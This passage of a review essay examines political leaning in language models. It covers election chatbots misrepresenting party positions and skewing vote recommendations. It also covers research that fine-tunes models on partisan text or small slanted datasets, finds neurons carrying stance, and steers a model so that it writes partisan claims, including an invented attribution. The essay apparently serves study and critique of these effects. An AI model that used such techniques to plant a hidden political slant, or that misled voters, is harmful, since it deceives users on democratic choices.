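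Five students built one such service, Wahl.Chat, for Germany's 2025 election. According to the Technical University of Munich's page *Wahl.chat*, it used GPT-4o with excerpts from party platforms and added other sources through the search service Perplexity. WAHLWEISE, a similar service, used Llama 3. Its developers needed no training data, but one of them says in heise online's *Electorally* that the platforms did not always contain a concrete answer to questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that parties answer directly, much as Swiss candidates answer smartvote.

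Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested both services in February 2025. They asked each one for five parties' positions on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, with two wordings of each question, and compared the replies with the parties' official answers. Wahl.Chat's replies differed in 25 per cent of cases and WAHLWEISE's in 54 per cent.

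Many of these differences involved a neutral answer. If a platform doesn't address a statement, a service that answers neutrally represents the platform correctly but still fails the test. Reversals are more serious, and Wahl.Chat produced them in 5.53 per cent of cases, or about 21 of 380. For example, the market-liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the party might oppose "exclusive use" of such fuels because it supports carbon trading and new technology, which confuses allowing these systems with requiring them. WAHLWEISE found no clear position on military aid to Ukraine in the Social Democrats' platform, although the party explicitly supports it there.

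Dormuth and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer the statements itself. It agreed with the Greens about 80 per cent of the time and with the far-right AfD 27 per cent. Yet Wahl.Chat, which ran on GPT-4o, reported the AfD's positions most accurately (79 per cent) and the Greens' least accurately (68 per cent). Evidently, a model's default leaning does not reliably predict which parties it will represent well. The services changed quickly, and the team could not reproduce all its Wahl.Chat results a week later.

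Newer models make few mistakes when they have the right passage. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash by giving them short statements of German and Dutch parties' positions, so the models did not have to search for them. Other models scored the answers for faithfulness, impartiality and appropriate certainty, without human checks. On the German material, the average score was 97 per cent with a clear passage, 86 per cent with none, 85 per cent with a vague one and 80 per cent with two that conflicted. When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer, while the other two often answered from what they had learned in training.

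The models also followed the passage when Peters and colleagues replaced it with an opposing party's position. A service can therefore keep up with changes in a party's position by replacing the text, whereas the Swiss model would need retraining. However, training may reproduce tone better. The three models given passages all tended to soften the parties' language, especially that of the AfD and the Left, while the Swiss model succeeded most clearly in sounding like the candidates.

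Without a passage to read, models are better at comparing parties than at rating each one. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties put on various issues. The models chose the correct one of four levels 22.4 per cent of the time, but always choosing the lowest level would have scored 37.9 per cent. When asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, they were right 58.1 per cent of the time, while always giving the same answer would have scored at most 22.2 per cent. With the correct levels in the prompt, accuracy on the first task rose to 95.6 per cent. The test measured emphasis, not stance, but the results suggest that a model could make parties sound suitably different while misjudging how extreme each one's positions are.

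### Models as voting advisers

Voters also ask chatbots which party to choose. Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, and how much they cared about each issue. For just under 70 per cent, the model chose the same party as a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties. Following its advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their views, and about 12 per cent to one further away. But the model recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of voters, compared with about 19 per cent under the formula, and the Left to under 2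 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. These errors are not what one would expect from the left-leaning default that most audits of chat models find.

Danish results show a similar mismatch. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a study led by Stephanie Brandl, who also co-authored the European Parliament experiment. The models' own answers placed them at or to the left of the centre. But when they advised fictitious voters, they disproportionately often recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance.

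Chatbots did worse on the Hungarian election of 2026. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes tests in March of the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, using profiles that exactly matched a party's positions. Given the profile of Tisza, the main opposition party, ChatGPT put Tisza first in none of its ten answers and Gemini in one. Given the profile of the governing party, Fidesz, ChatGPT identified it in five answers and Gemini in ten. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority, as Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*. Every answer to the Tisza profile also discussed parties that weren't running, so the models were probably using outdated information about Hungarian politics.

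## Training on partisan journalism, books and social media posts

Party platforms, parliamentary speeches and candidates' comments come from people who hold or seek office. Journalists, authors and social media users produce far more political text, but no party has adopted it, so researchers have to infer its politics from the publication that printed it or the community that posted it. Some researchers have trained models on such text unmodified. Others first used a second language model to turn it into questions and answers, or to write many of the partisan answers.

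### Tweets by Democrats and Republicans

Training a model to continue raw text takes the least preparation, because nobody has to construct prompts. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) did this with tweets from January 2019 to April 2020. It trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4,759,441 tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. It classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

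Jiang and colleagues then gave each copy the start of a sentence, such as "Joe Biden is the", and generated 1,000 completions. A classifier labelled each completion negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (+1), and the copy with the higher average counted as the more favourable. They compared the results with an April 2020 survey in which 3,080 American adults rated 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. In 97 per cent of cases, averaged over five runs, the more favourable copy belonged to the party whose supporters gave the higher rating. Few other experiments compare a model with the opinions of the people who wrote its training text.

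A much simpler method, searching the tweets for each name or surname and averaging the sentiment of the results, gave the right answer for 28 of the 30 items, against about 29 for the trained copies. The copies were also partly repeating their training data. Jiang and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the Republican copy's completions and 70 per cent of the Democratic copy's appeared in it. The task was fairly easy too, since always answering "Democrats" would have been right for 21 items.

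### Partisan news and forum posts

CommunityLM measured sympathies, such as which party likes Joe Biden more, and had no left-right scale. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used the Political Compass Test instead. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another small model from 2019, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts in the same three categories. They sorted the news by AllSides ratings and the posts by existing lists of partisan communities. The centrist Reddit posts came from communities that don't discuss politics, so they can serve as control text. A classifier removed potentially hateful content from all six collections.

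RoBERTa is trained to fill in missing words, so Feng and colleagues tested it with a fill-in-the-blank sentence. They added "I ___ with this statement" after each statement on the questionnaire, then summed the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support" and, separately, of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". If the first group leads by 0.45 to 0.40, the answer counts as "agree", and if it leads by more than 0.3, the answer counts as "strongly agree". Small changes in probability can therefore flip answers and add up to a large shift in the model's overall score.

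The most striking result came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to -3.03. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. The 1.60 can't be the average size of the three Reddit shifts, because the left-leaning shift of 6.00 alone would bring that average to at least 2.00. Shifts in opposite directions probably offset each other. Feng and colleagues write that news influences economic values more than social media does, but by their own averages Reddit text moved both scores further.

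When Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more epochs, its economic score stayed near the centre and its social score never came close to either end of the scale. They conclude that it is hard to change a model's existing leanings.

Feng and colleagues also divided the training text at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump first took office. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre. But RoBERTa ended up further left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts from after that date than when trained on earlier ones. They suspect that the model had picked up right-wing users' hostility to the economic establishment, which would mean that its score described the posts' economic views better than the label "right-leaning" did.

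### Detecting hate speech and false claims

Feng and colleagues then trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false political claims, two tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. Every version trained on the same examples for these tasks, so any differences should come from the earlier partisan text. The table shows how well each version detected hate speech against four groups, scored out of 100.

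| Earlier training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 85.63 | 86.22 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 86.20 | 85.13 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.93 | 86.35 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 83.69 | 86.86 |

Versions trained on left-leaning text were one or two points better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report that versions trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their figures only partly support this, because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the best of the four at detecting hate speech against white people but the worst at detecting it against men.

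The left-trained and right-trained versions of RoBERTa were each stricter about false claims from the other side's media. In one example, Trump tells voters that crime is reaching record levels. The left-trained versions correctly labeled the claim false, while the right-trained ones accepted it. In another, Bernie Sanders compares water prices in Flint, Michigan, with those in Vermont. The left-trained versions accepted this claim, which the dataset also labels false, and the right-trained ones rejected it. Overall accuracy was 88.80 per cent for the original RoBERTa, 88.61 per cent for the version trained on left-leaning news and 86.01 per cent for the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts.

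These results are useful because they show that partisan text changed the models' behaviour on tasks with right and wrong answers, rather than on questionnaires. But the models may not have acquired opinions. Training on many posts about racism exposes a model to more of the vocabulary people use to discuss it, which could help it detect racist abuse whatever views the posts expressed.

### RightWingGPT and its successors

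Rozado's first RightWingGPT, from early 2023, learned from answers he curated rather than directly from journalism or books. The answers drew partly on conservative thinkers such as Milton Friedman and Thomas Sowell. The 354 answers to political test questions in the training set covered 11 tests, according to an earlier blog post by Rozado quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. The number of longer answers is 489 in that post but 224 in his later account. Rozado then used another OpenAI model to reword the material, which brought the total to 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers.

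This weakens the evidence from the model's test scores. A questionnaire can reveal a general change in a model's answers only if the model hasn't already learned what to answer. Rozado avoided the most direct form of this problem by scoring the model on tests that weren't in the training data, but popular political tests cover many of the same subjects, including abortion, the death penalty and taxes on the rich. A model that has learned a conservative answer to one test's question on abortion, in several wordings, hardly has to generalise to answer another test's question on it. The scores show that the model learned conservative answers to typical test questions, but they are weak evidence about its answers to other questions. Rozado also let selected people talk to the model at length, and all of them found its answers right-leaning.

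For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado used journalism and books. He trained three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, with two passes through the data for each.

| Model | Main sources | Text snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | The Atlantic, The New Yorker; books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | National Review, The American Conservative; books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
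| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; *Developmental Politics* by Steve McIntosh | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Publications with the same political label can disagree sharply. Opponents of the coming Iraq war founded The American Conservative in 2002, while National Review supported the war. A model trained on both under the single label "right" learns from contradictory positions on foreign policy.

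All three training sets also contained answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to political questions, though Rozado doesn't report how many. These answers probably made up most of DepolarizingGPT's 17.1 million training tokens, since a book has perhaps 150,000 tokens and the think tank would need to have published the equivalent of more than a hundred books to supply that many.

Rozado gave the models the Political Compass Test and three other two-axis tests: the Political Spectrum Quiz, the Political Coordinates Test and Eysenck's political test. RightWingGPT moved to the right on all four and LeftWingGPT to the left, while DepolarizingGPT was on average closer to the centre. Seven other tests gave similar results. The paper charts the positions but doesn't print the scores, so the sizes of the shifts are unclear. The 24 ordinary chat models in the same study averaged -3.69 on the economic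 axis of the Political Compass and -4.19 on the social one.

The training changed the answers, but the cause is uncertain because Rozado didn't train a version on the journalism and books alone. He also doesn't say whether the generated answers responded to questions like those in the tests. If they did, these models have the same weakness as the 2023 one, and the magazine articles may have contributed little to their scores.

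Rozado later combined the three models into a public chatbot that answers each question from the left, from the right and from a "depolarizing" viewpoint. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh explain that the third answer should go beyond centrism and avoid merely compromising between the two sides. A test score near zero can't show whether it does, because, as Rozado notes in the 2024 paper, a model can score near zero either because its answers are moderate or because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out.

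### Comparing the models with members of Congress

Political tests also restrict a model to fixed answers, which is one reason Rozado (2025) added a comparison based on free text in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. From speeches in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022, he extracted the 1,000 two-word phrases most distinctive of Democrats and the 1,000 most distinctive of Republicans. "Minimum wage" and "gun violence" are typical Democratic phrases, and "balanced budget" and "southern border" are typical Republican ones. Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures.

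To compare the phrases, he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two sources use a set of phrases in identical proportions and grows as the proportions differ. The score is

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

so a negative score means that the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. Suppose there were only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "balanced budget". Democrats use them in the proportion 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and the model 60 to 40. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence from the Democrats is 0.035 and from the Republicans 0.125, for a score of -0.09.

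The method works reasonably well on news articles. When Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 outlets, the scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' politics.

LeftWingGPT's language was clearly closer to the Democrats', but RightWingGPT's was only slightly closer to the Republicans'. Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may simply be more partisan, or that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". His selection of phrases could also have contributed to the difference, because he excluded congressional jargon by keeping only phrases that were reasonably common in the New York Times, which may have removed some that are common in conservative media.

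Every ordinary chat model in the comparison sounded more like the Democrats than the Republicans, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the starting point for both fine-tuned models. To reach even a slightly Republican score, RightWingGPT had to cross from the Democratic side, which LeftWingGPT did not have to do, so RightWingGPT could end up with the milder position and still have shifted more.

For two other free-text measures in the study, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated how favourably each model wrote about left-wing and right-wing public figures. Both partisan models leaned in the intended direction, so their training affected more than their answers to multiple-choice questions.

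### From social media posts to preference pairs

In their PoliTune experiments, Agiza and colleagues used left-leaning posts from Reddit and right-leaning posts from Truth Social. They filtered both sets by having Llama 3 70B, a larger version of the model they wanted to train, rate each post from 0 to 3. For the right-leaning set, 0 meant no political content, 1 meant left-leaning content, 2 meant the post could express conservative views, and 3 meant it expressed them strongly.

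Agiza and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to write instructions for the remaining posts, which gave them about 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because the posts were often badly written, the researchers also had Llama 3 70B write two answers of its own to each instruction, one in line with the intended ideology and one in line with the opposing party. They prompted it to give the opposing answer a similar length and similar points. This produced 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning preference pairs. The appendix prints the wrong prompt for the preferred right-leaning answers, a request for the Democratic party's views, but the sample pairs show that the preferred answers were conservative.

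They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss can be written as −log σ(β(a − b)), where a and b are the changes, since the start of training, in the logarithms of the preferred and the rejected answer's probabilities. The quantity β(a − b) works like a difference between two ratings, and σ turns it into the probability that a judge would choose the preferred answer. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible. With β = 0.1, as in PoliTune, four possible outcomes have these losses:

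| | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both answers become likelier | +5 | +5 | 0.69 |
| Only the preferred answer becomes likelier | +5 | -5 | 0.31 |
| Both become less likely, the rejected one more so | -5 | -15 | 0.31 |

In a 100-token answer, a change of +5 means that each token has become only about 5 per cent more likely on average.

Learning a style that both answers share doesn't lower the DPO loss (second row), but it does lower the loss under ORPO, the method used on the Swiss candidates' comments. A drawback of DPO is that the loss can fall as much when the model learns to avoid the Democratic answer as when it learns to give the Republican one (last row). DPO also trains the model on any consistent difference between the answers, political or not. If Llama 3 70B wrote its Republican answers in an angrier tone, the trained model would learn that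 tone too.

Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and report that both kinds of question-and-answer data moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass and in GPT-4's grading, though they give the scores only in charts. The GPT-4 grading also used a narrow set of five prompts, one of them a duplicate, about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. The answers show which side a model favours, which it could easily have picked up from the posts, but little about its views on policy.

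The sample answers are mixed. The right-trained Mistral called public education "a joke", while the left-trained copy called it "a fundamental right". But when asked about its ideology, the left-trained copy replied, "I'm a libertarian, I believe in the rule of law". A Llama model trained on preference pairs strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, usually a right-wing position, but gave "a more equitable economy" as one of its reasons.

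### Does raw text move a model less?

Agiza and colleagues found raw text less efficient than question-and-answer data, but their only evidence is one chart of a model's path across the Political Compass during training. They don't say which model it was or which way they were trying to move it, and they give no scores. They also don't report whether the two kinds of data came from the same posts, or whether training lasted equally long. If the raw text wasn't filtered, for instance, irrelevant posts could explain the result.

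Other experiments show that raw text can have a large effect. It moved RoBERTa's social score by six points in Feng and colleagues' study, and it led the two copies in CommunityLM to produce text with clearly different sympathies. In both cases the test resembled the training. RoBERTa was trained and tested on filling in missing words, while the CommunityLM copies were trained to continue tweets and tested on the same task. Llama 3 and Mistral, however, were trained to write posts but tested with a questionnaire. Raw text may have changed how they would continue a post without changing how they answered questions. Similarly, the copies trained on European Parliament speeches learned to argue like politicians but often picked an option that contradicted their argument.

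A researcher could test whether the training format explains PoliTune's result by training two copies of a model on the same posts for the same number of steps, one on the raw text and one with an instruction before each post. Both copies would then answer a questionnaire and complete unfinished posts. The format would explain the result if the copy trained on raw text shifted as far as the other when completing posts but not when answering the questionnaire.

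### Who writes the partisan answers

Rewriting posts as clean answers makes training easier, but it also changes whose views the model learns. In PoliTune's preference pairs, Llama 3 70B supplies the opinion, taking its topic and starting point from a Truth Social post. One of its conservative answers reads like a general idea of an American conservative. It names the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute as institutions "that share my values", and Fox News and Breitbart as trusted news sources. The Cato Institute is libertarian and argues for free trade and more immigration, so it would be an odd choice for many Truth Social users.

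Before training begins, the filter could also remove posts in which Truth Social users depart from standard conservatism. If a user defends tariffs or opposes cuts to Medicare, for example, Llama 3 70B might rate the post as left-leaning and discard it.

Rozado also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write answers for its own training. The model could already give right-leaning answers on request, so these examples can't have taught it new positions. They made it give such answers without being asked to lean right. This may be one reason a few thousand examples are enough to shift a model's answers so far.

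A model's picture of a party can still be fairly accurate without extra training. Jiang and colleagues also tested Curie, a version of GPT-3 from 2020, by starting its sentences with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think". It identified which party viewed each person or group in the survey more favourably in 28 of 30 cases. One of its two mistakes concerned Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became famous during the pandemic. Curie's training data ended in October 2019, before the pandemic, while the copies trained on tweets had data up to April 2020. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic copy gave "hero" a probability of 10 per cent, while the Republican copy's most likely word was "liar", at 3 per cent. This is weak evidence, since it is a single item and the parties' ratings of Fauci were close, but it illustrates how real posts can add a community's reaction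 to events that the writing model has never read about.

Neither Rozado nor Agiza and colleagues compared their models with a survey of the people the models were supposed to resemble. They also didn't test what the original text contributed. One test for PoliTune would be to have Llama 3 70B answer the same instructions without seeing any posts, then train a model on those answers. If that model ended up in the same position, the posts would have contributed only the topics.

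### The politics of ordinary training data

Developers also pretrain models on text that includes partisan journalism and social media posts. In a 2024 study, Rozado could not establish whether the left-leaning answers of most chat models come from that text or from later training. Models that had only been pretrained scored near the political centre, but their answers were often incoherent, and their scores were hard to distinguish from those of random answers.

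In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label samples of training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The study's later revision covers the model families OLMo 3, Falcon and Pythia, whose developers have published training data. About 5 per cent of the documents from the first stage of training were political, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. A smaller share of OLMo's later training data was political, about 2.5 per cent, but the imbalance was greater, at 6.3 to 1 in the supervised stage and 4.5 to 1 in the preference stage.

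They then calculated how strongly the documents and the models supported or opposed policies on eight issues, such as environmental protection, migration, and law and order. The correlation between the two across the eight issues averaged 0.88. It was highest for OLMo's supervised stage (0.96) and lowest for Pythia (0.66), where it was not statistically significant. OLMo's positions already pointed in the same direction after the first stage of training, which suggests that later training strengthened an existing leaning.

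Ceron and colleagues trained no models, so their evidence differs from that of a fine-tuning experiment, in which researchers change the text and observe whether the model changes. They state that their correlations don't show that altering the data would shift a model's behaviour proportionally. The correlations could have a common cause. For example, environmental protection may be popular both with people who write web pages and with the people who later rate a model's answers.

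The correlations are harder to interpret because the four collections of first-stage data had very similar positions on the eight issues, correlating with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon's positions would therefore probably correlate with OLMo's training data almost as well as with Falcon's own. The correlation also ignores how far left or right the positions are overall, so it would still be perfect if a model were less left-leaning than its training data by the same amount on every issue.

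Because OLMo's data are public, other researchers could run the missing experiment by repeating the supervised stage without its political documents, or with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing ones, and comparing the resulting model's positions with the original's.

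## How training on one political issue changes answers on others

Most of the experiments so far trained models on text about many issues at once. If such a model's answers on gun control change, the cause may be that some of the text was about guns. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained models, mainly Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, on one issue at a time and tested them on five others. Later researchers have reused their training set, IdeoINST, to study how training on one issue affects answers on others.

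### Paired answers on six topics

IdeoINST has about 6,000 questions, with just over 1,000 on each of six topics: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. Chen and colleagues started from Pew Research Center survey questions, including 37 on immigration and 92 on crime and guns. They showed GPT-4 five questions at a time and had it write 20 more on the same topic. They discarded new questions worded too much like existing ones, added the rest to the pool and repeated the process.

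GPT-4 then answered each question twice, once from a left-leaning perspective and once from a right-leaning one, in under 100 words and without stating the perspective. The left-leaning answer about a border wall calls the wall "not at all effective" and recommends addressing the causes of migration. The right-leaning answer calls it potentially "very beneficial" as a deterrent that upholds the rule of law.

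The right-leaning answers vary in strength. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify them, it labelled 64 per cent of those on science as neutral, 49 per cent on gender and 44 per cent on race, but only about 10 per cent on the other three topics.

A question about immigrants and crime would teach a model about two topics at once, so the team had GPT-3.5 find and remove questions in each topic's training set that also touched on any of the other five topics. The filter checked only the questions, so the answers could still bring in other topics. One right-leaning answer in the immigration set defends a hard line by citing the safety and "economic stability" of citizens, which are arguments about crime and the economy.

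The team used supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 question-answer pairs, with a separate copy of each model for each topic and side. They trained Llama-2-7B for three passes through the data and GPT-3.5 for two.

### From immigration to guns

GPT-4 labelled the answers, and the average scores run from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Chen and colleagues open their paper with the example of a model that learns right-leaning answers on immigration and then changes its view of police officers in schools, a question from the guns topic. The measured shifts for this pair of topics were:

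| Model | Training answers on immigration | Shift on immigration | Shift on guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Right-leaning | +1.16 | +0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | Left-leaning | -0.70 | -0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | Right-leaning | +0.90 | -0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | Left-leaning | -0.97 | -0.51 |

After right-leaning training on immigration, GPT-3.5's share of right-leaning answers on guns rose from 33 to 76 per cent. Llama-2-7B's share fell from 46 to 27 per cent. Its share of neutral answers rose from 2 to 21 per cent, while its share of left-leaning answers stayed at 52 per cent.

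The slant of the training answers affected even Llama-2-7B. On guns, the right-trained copy ended up 0.31 to the right of the left-trained one, compared with 1.45 for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning itself may have pushed both Llama copies to the left, since the model also moved left when Chen and colleagues trained it on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers.

Llama-2-7B's worst case was training on immigration and testing on guns. Right-leaning training moved its answers to the right in 27 of the 30 combinations of a training topic and a different test topic. The average shift across all 30 was 0.54, about half the average on the trained topics (1.03). GPT-3.5 moved right in all 30, with an average shift of 1.18 on untrained topics and 1.28 on trained ones, so the topic of the training answers made little difference. Training on right-leaning crime answers moved GPT-3.5's science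 answers further right (1.02) than training on right-leaning science answers did (0.94), perhaps because so many of the science training answers were close to neutral.

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to manipulate, but their evidence is weak. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size, and the model differs from Llama-2-7B in its earlier training and in how the team fine-tuned it. The best-controlled comparison is between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which had the same original training data. The 13B model moved further right but less far left, and its more left-leaning starting point could explain both differences.

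The scores also depend on how the team obtained and judged the answers. In the published prompt, the team asks for a response that reflects "a distinct political ideology", which discourages the hedging an ordinary user might see. Because GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, a copy could also have raised its score by learning phrases that GPT-4 rates as right-leaning. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the copies statements from the Political Compass Test and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. Right-leaning training on immigration shifted GPT-3.5 by +0.63 on these statements but Llama-2-7B by only +0.16. So the transfer in GPT-3.5 doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement, but Llama-2-7B's rightward shift looks much weaker on questions from outside IdeoINST.

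### Fewer examples and diluted data

Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on different numbers of answers about gender. A hundred left-leaning examples moved its scores on economics and race close to -1 and its score on immigration to about -0.7. A hundred right-leaning examples moved its scores on economics and race clearly to the right but had almost no effect on immigration, which shifted only gradually as the team added more examples. By GPT-4's own labels, only 43 per cent of the gender answers in the right-leaning set lean right, so a hundred examples probably included fewer than fifty that clearly leaned right.

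In another test, the team mixed 1,000 slanted answers about gender with all 52,000 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset. The slanted answers made up only 2 per cent of the mixture but still substantially shifted the model's answers on other topics. The same percentage may not be enough in a smaller dataset. In a set of 5,000 examples, 2 per cent would be only 100, and the team didn't test so few slanted examples mixed with ordinary ones.

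### Neurons shared across topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and two versions of Qwen2.5. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each IdeoINST topic, then compared the copies' neurons. A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token.

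Both copies read the same questions and answers. If the answers contain T tokens in total, neuron i gets the score

Sᵢ = √{(1/T) × Σₜ [aᵢ(right copy, t) − aᵢ(left copy, t)]²}

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation at token t. Suppose a neuron's activations on three tokens are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in the right-trained copy and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 in the left-trained one. The differences are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, and the score is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Changes that fine-tuning makes to both copies alike cancel out.

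For each topic, the team selected the neurons with the highest scores, about 5 per cent of the total. It called a neuron "general" if it was selected for all six topics and "topic-specific" if it was selected for a topic but was not general:

G = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ N₆ and Sⱼ = Nⱼ \ G

Here Nⱼ is the set of neurons selected for topic j, G is the set of general neurons, which were selected for every topic, and Sⱼ is the set specific to topic j. "Specific" is used loosely, since a neuron selected for five of the six topics counts as specific to each of the five. General neurons made up 4.35 per cent of the total and topic-specific ones 0.65 per cent, so nearly nine in ten of the neurons selected for a topic were general.

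A shared political mechanism could explain that overlap, but so could the scoring method. The score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so a neuron with large activations might score highly after any kind of training. Comparing copies trained on opposing views about a non-political topic, such as cooking, would show how many of the same neurons score highly without political training.

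Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the neurons affect the answers. They recorded the neurons' activations in a right-trained copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it was writing, leaving all other neurons alone. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved Llama 3.1 8B to the right on all six topics. Inserting the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly moved its answers on their own topic. The patched activations are therefore enough to shift the model's answers, but this test doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning depends on these neurons. The team's proposed remedy helps to answer that question.

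The remedy, InhibitFT, blocks updates to the general neurons' output weights and biases during training. The team measured transfer as the root mean square of the shifts on the five untrained topics, so 0 means that none of them moved. The results for right-leaning training of Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
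| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, freezing the selected neurons reduced transfer by a third in this model and by 35 to 40 per cent in the other three. Freezing random neurons didn't reduce it, so the choice of neurons matters. The paper puts the average reduction at about 20 per cent, apparently because it reports the fall of 0.21 points as a percentage.

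Most of the transfer therefore survives. One reason may be that earlier layers can still change during training, so a frozen neuron can receive different inputs and produce different activations. Training may also work through other neurons. When the team froze many more neurons, by selecting the top 25 per cent for each topic instead of the top 5 per cent, transfer from crime rose again, from 0.43 to 0.70. The larger frozen set should include all the neurons in the smaller one, so if those neurons carried the transfer, freezing the larger set should have reduced it at least as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to a less precise separation of general from topic-specific neurons, but the rise also suggests that the political effect of training isn't tied to a fixed set of neurons.

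### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

At each of its 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B represents the text it has read so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Tam recorded these lists for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. For each layer, she then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from a weighted sum of the numbers. The partisan pattern she found is the direction these weights define in the space, along which Republican and Democratic tweets lie toward opposite ends.

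In the first few layers, the probes did little better than chance. At layer 18, the AUC was 0.945, so the probe would rank a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5 per cent of the time. On tweets it wasn't trained on, the AUC was 0.935.

Tam then changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model was completing 150 sentences. If h is the model's list of numbers and w is the partisan direction, scaled to length 1, removing the partisan component gives

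h′ = h − (h · w)w

To push the model towards a party, Tam instead moved h along the direction by 15 to 30 per cent of its length. When pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an invented estimate to a real Republican congressman.

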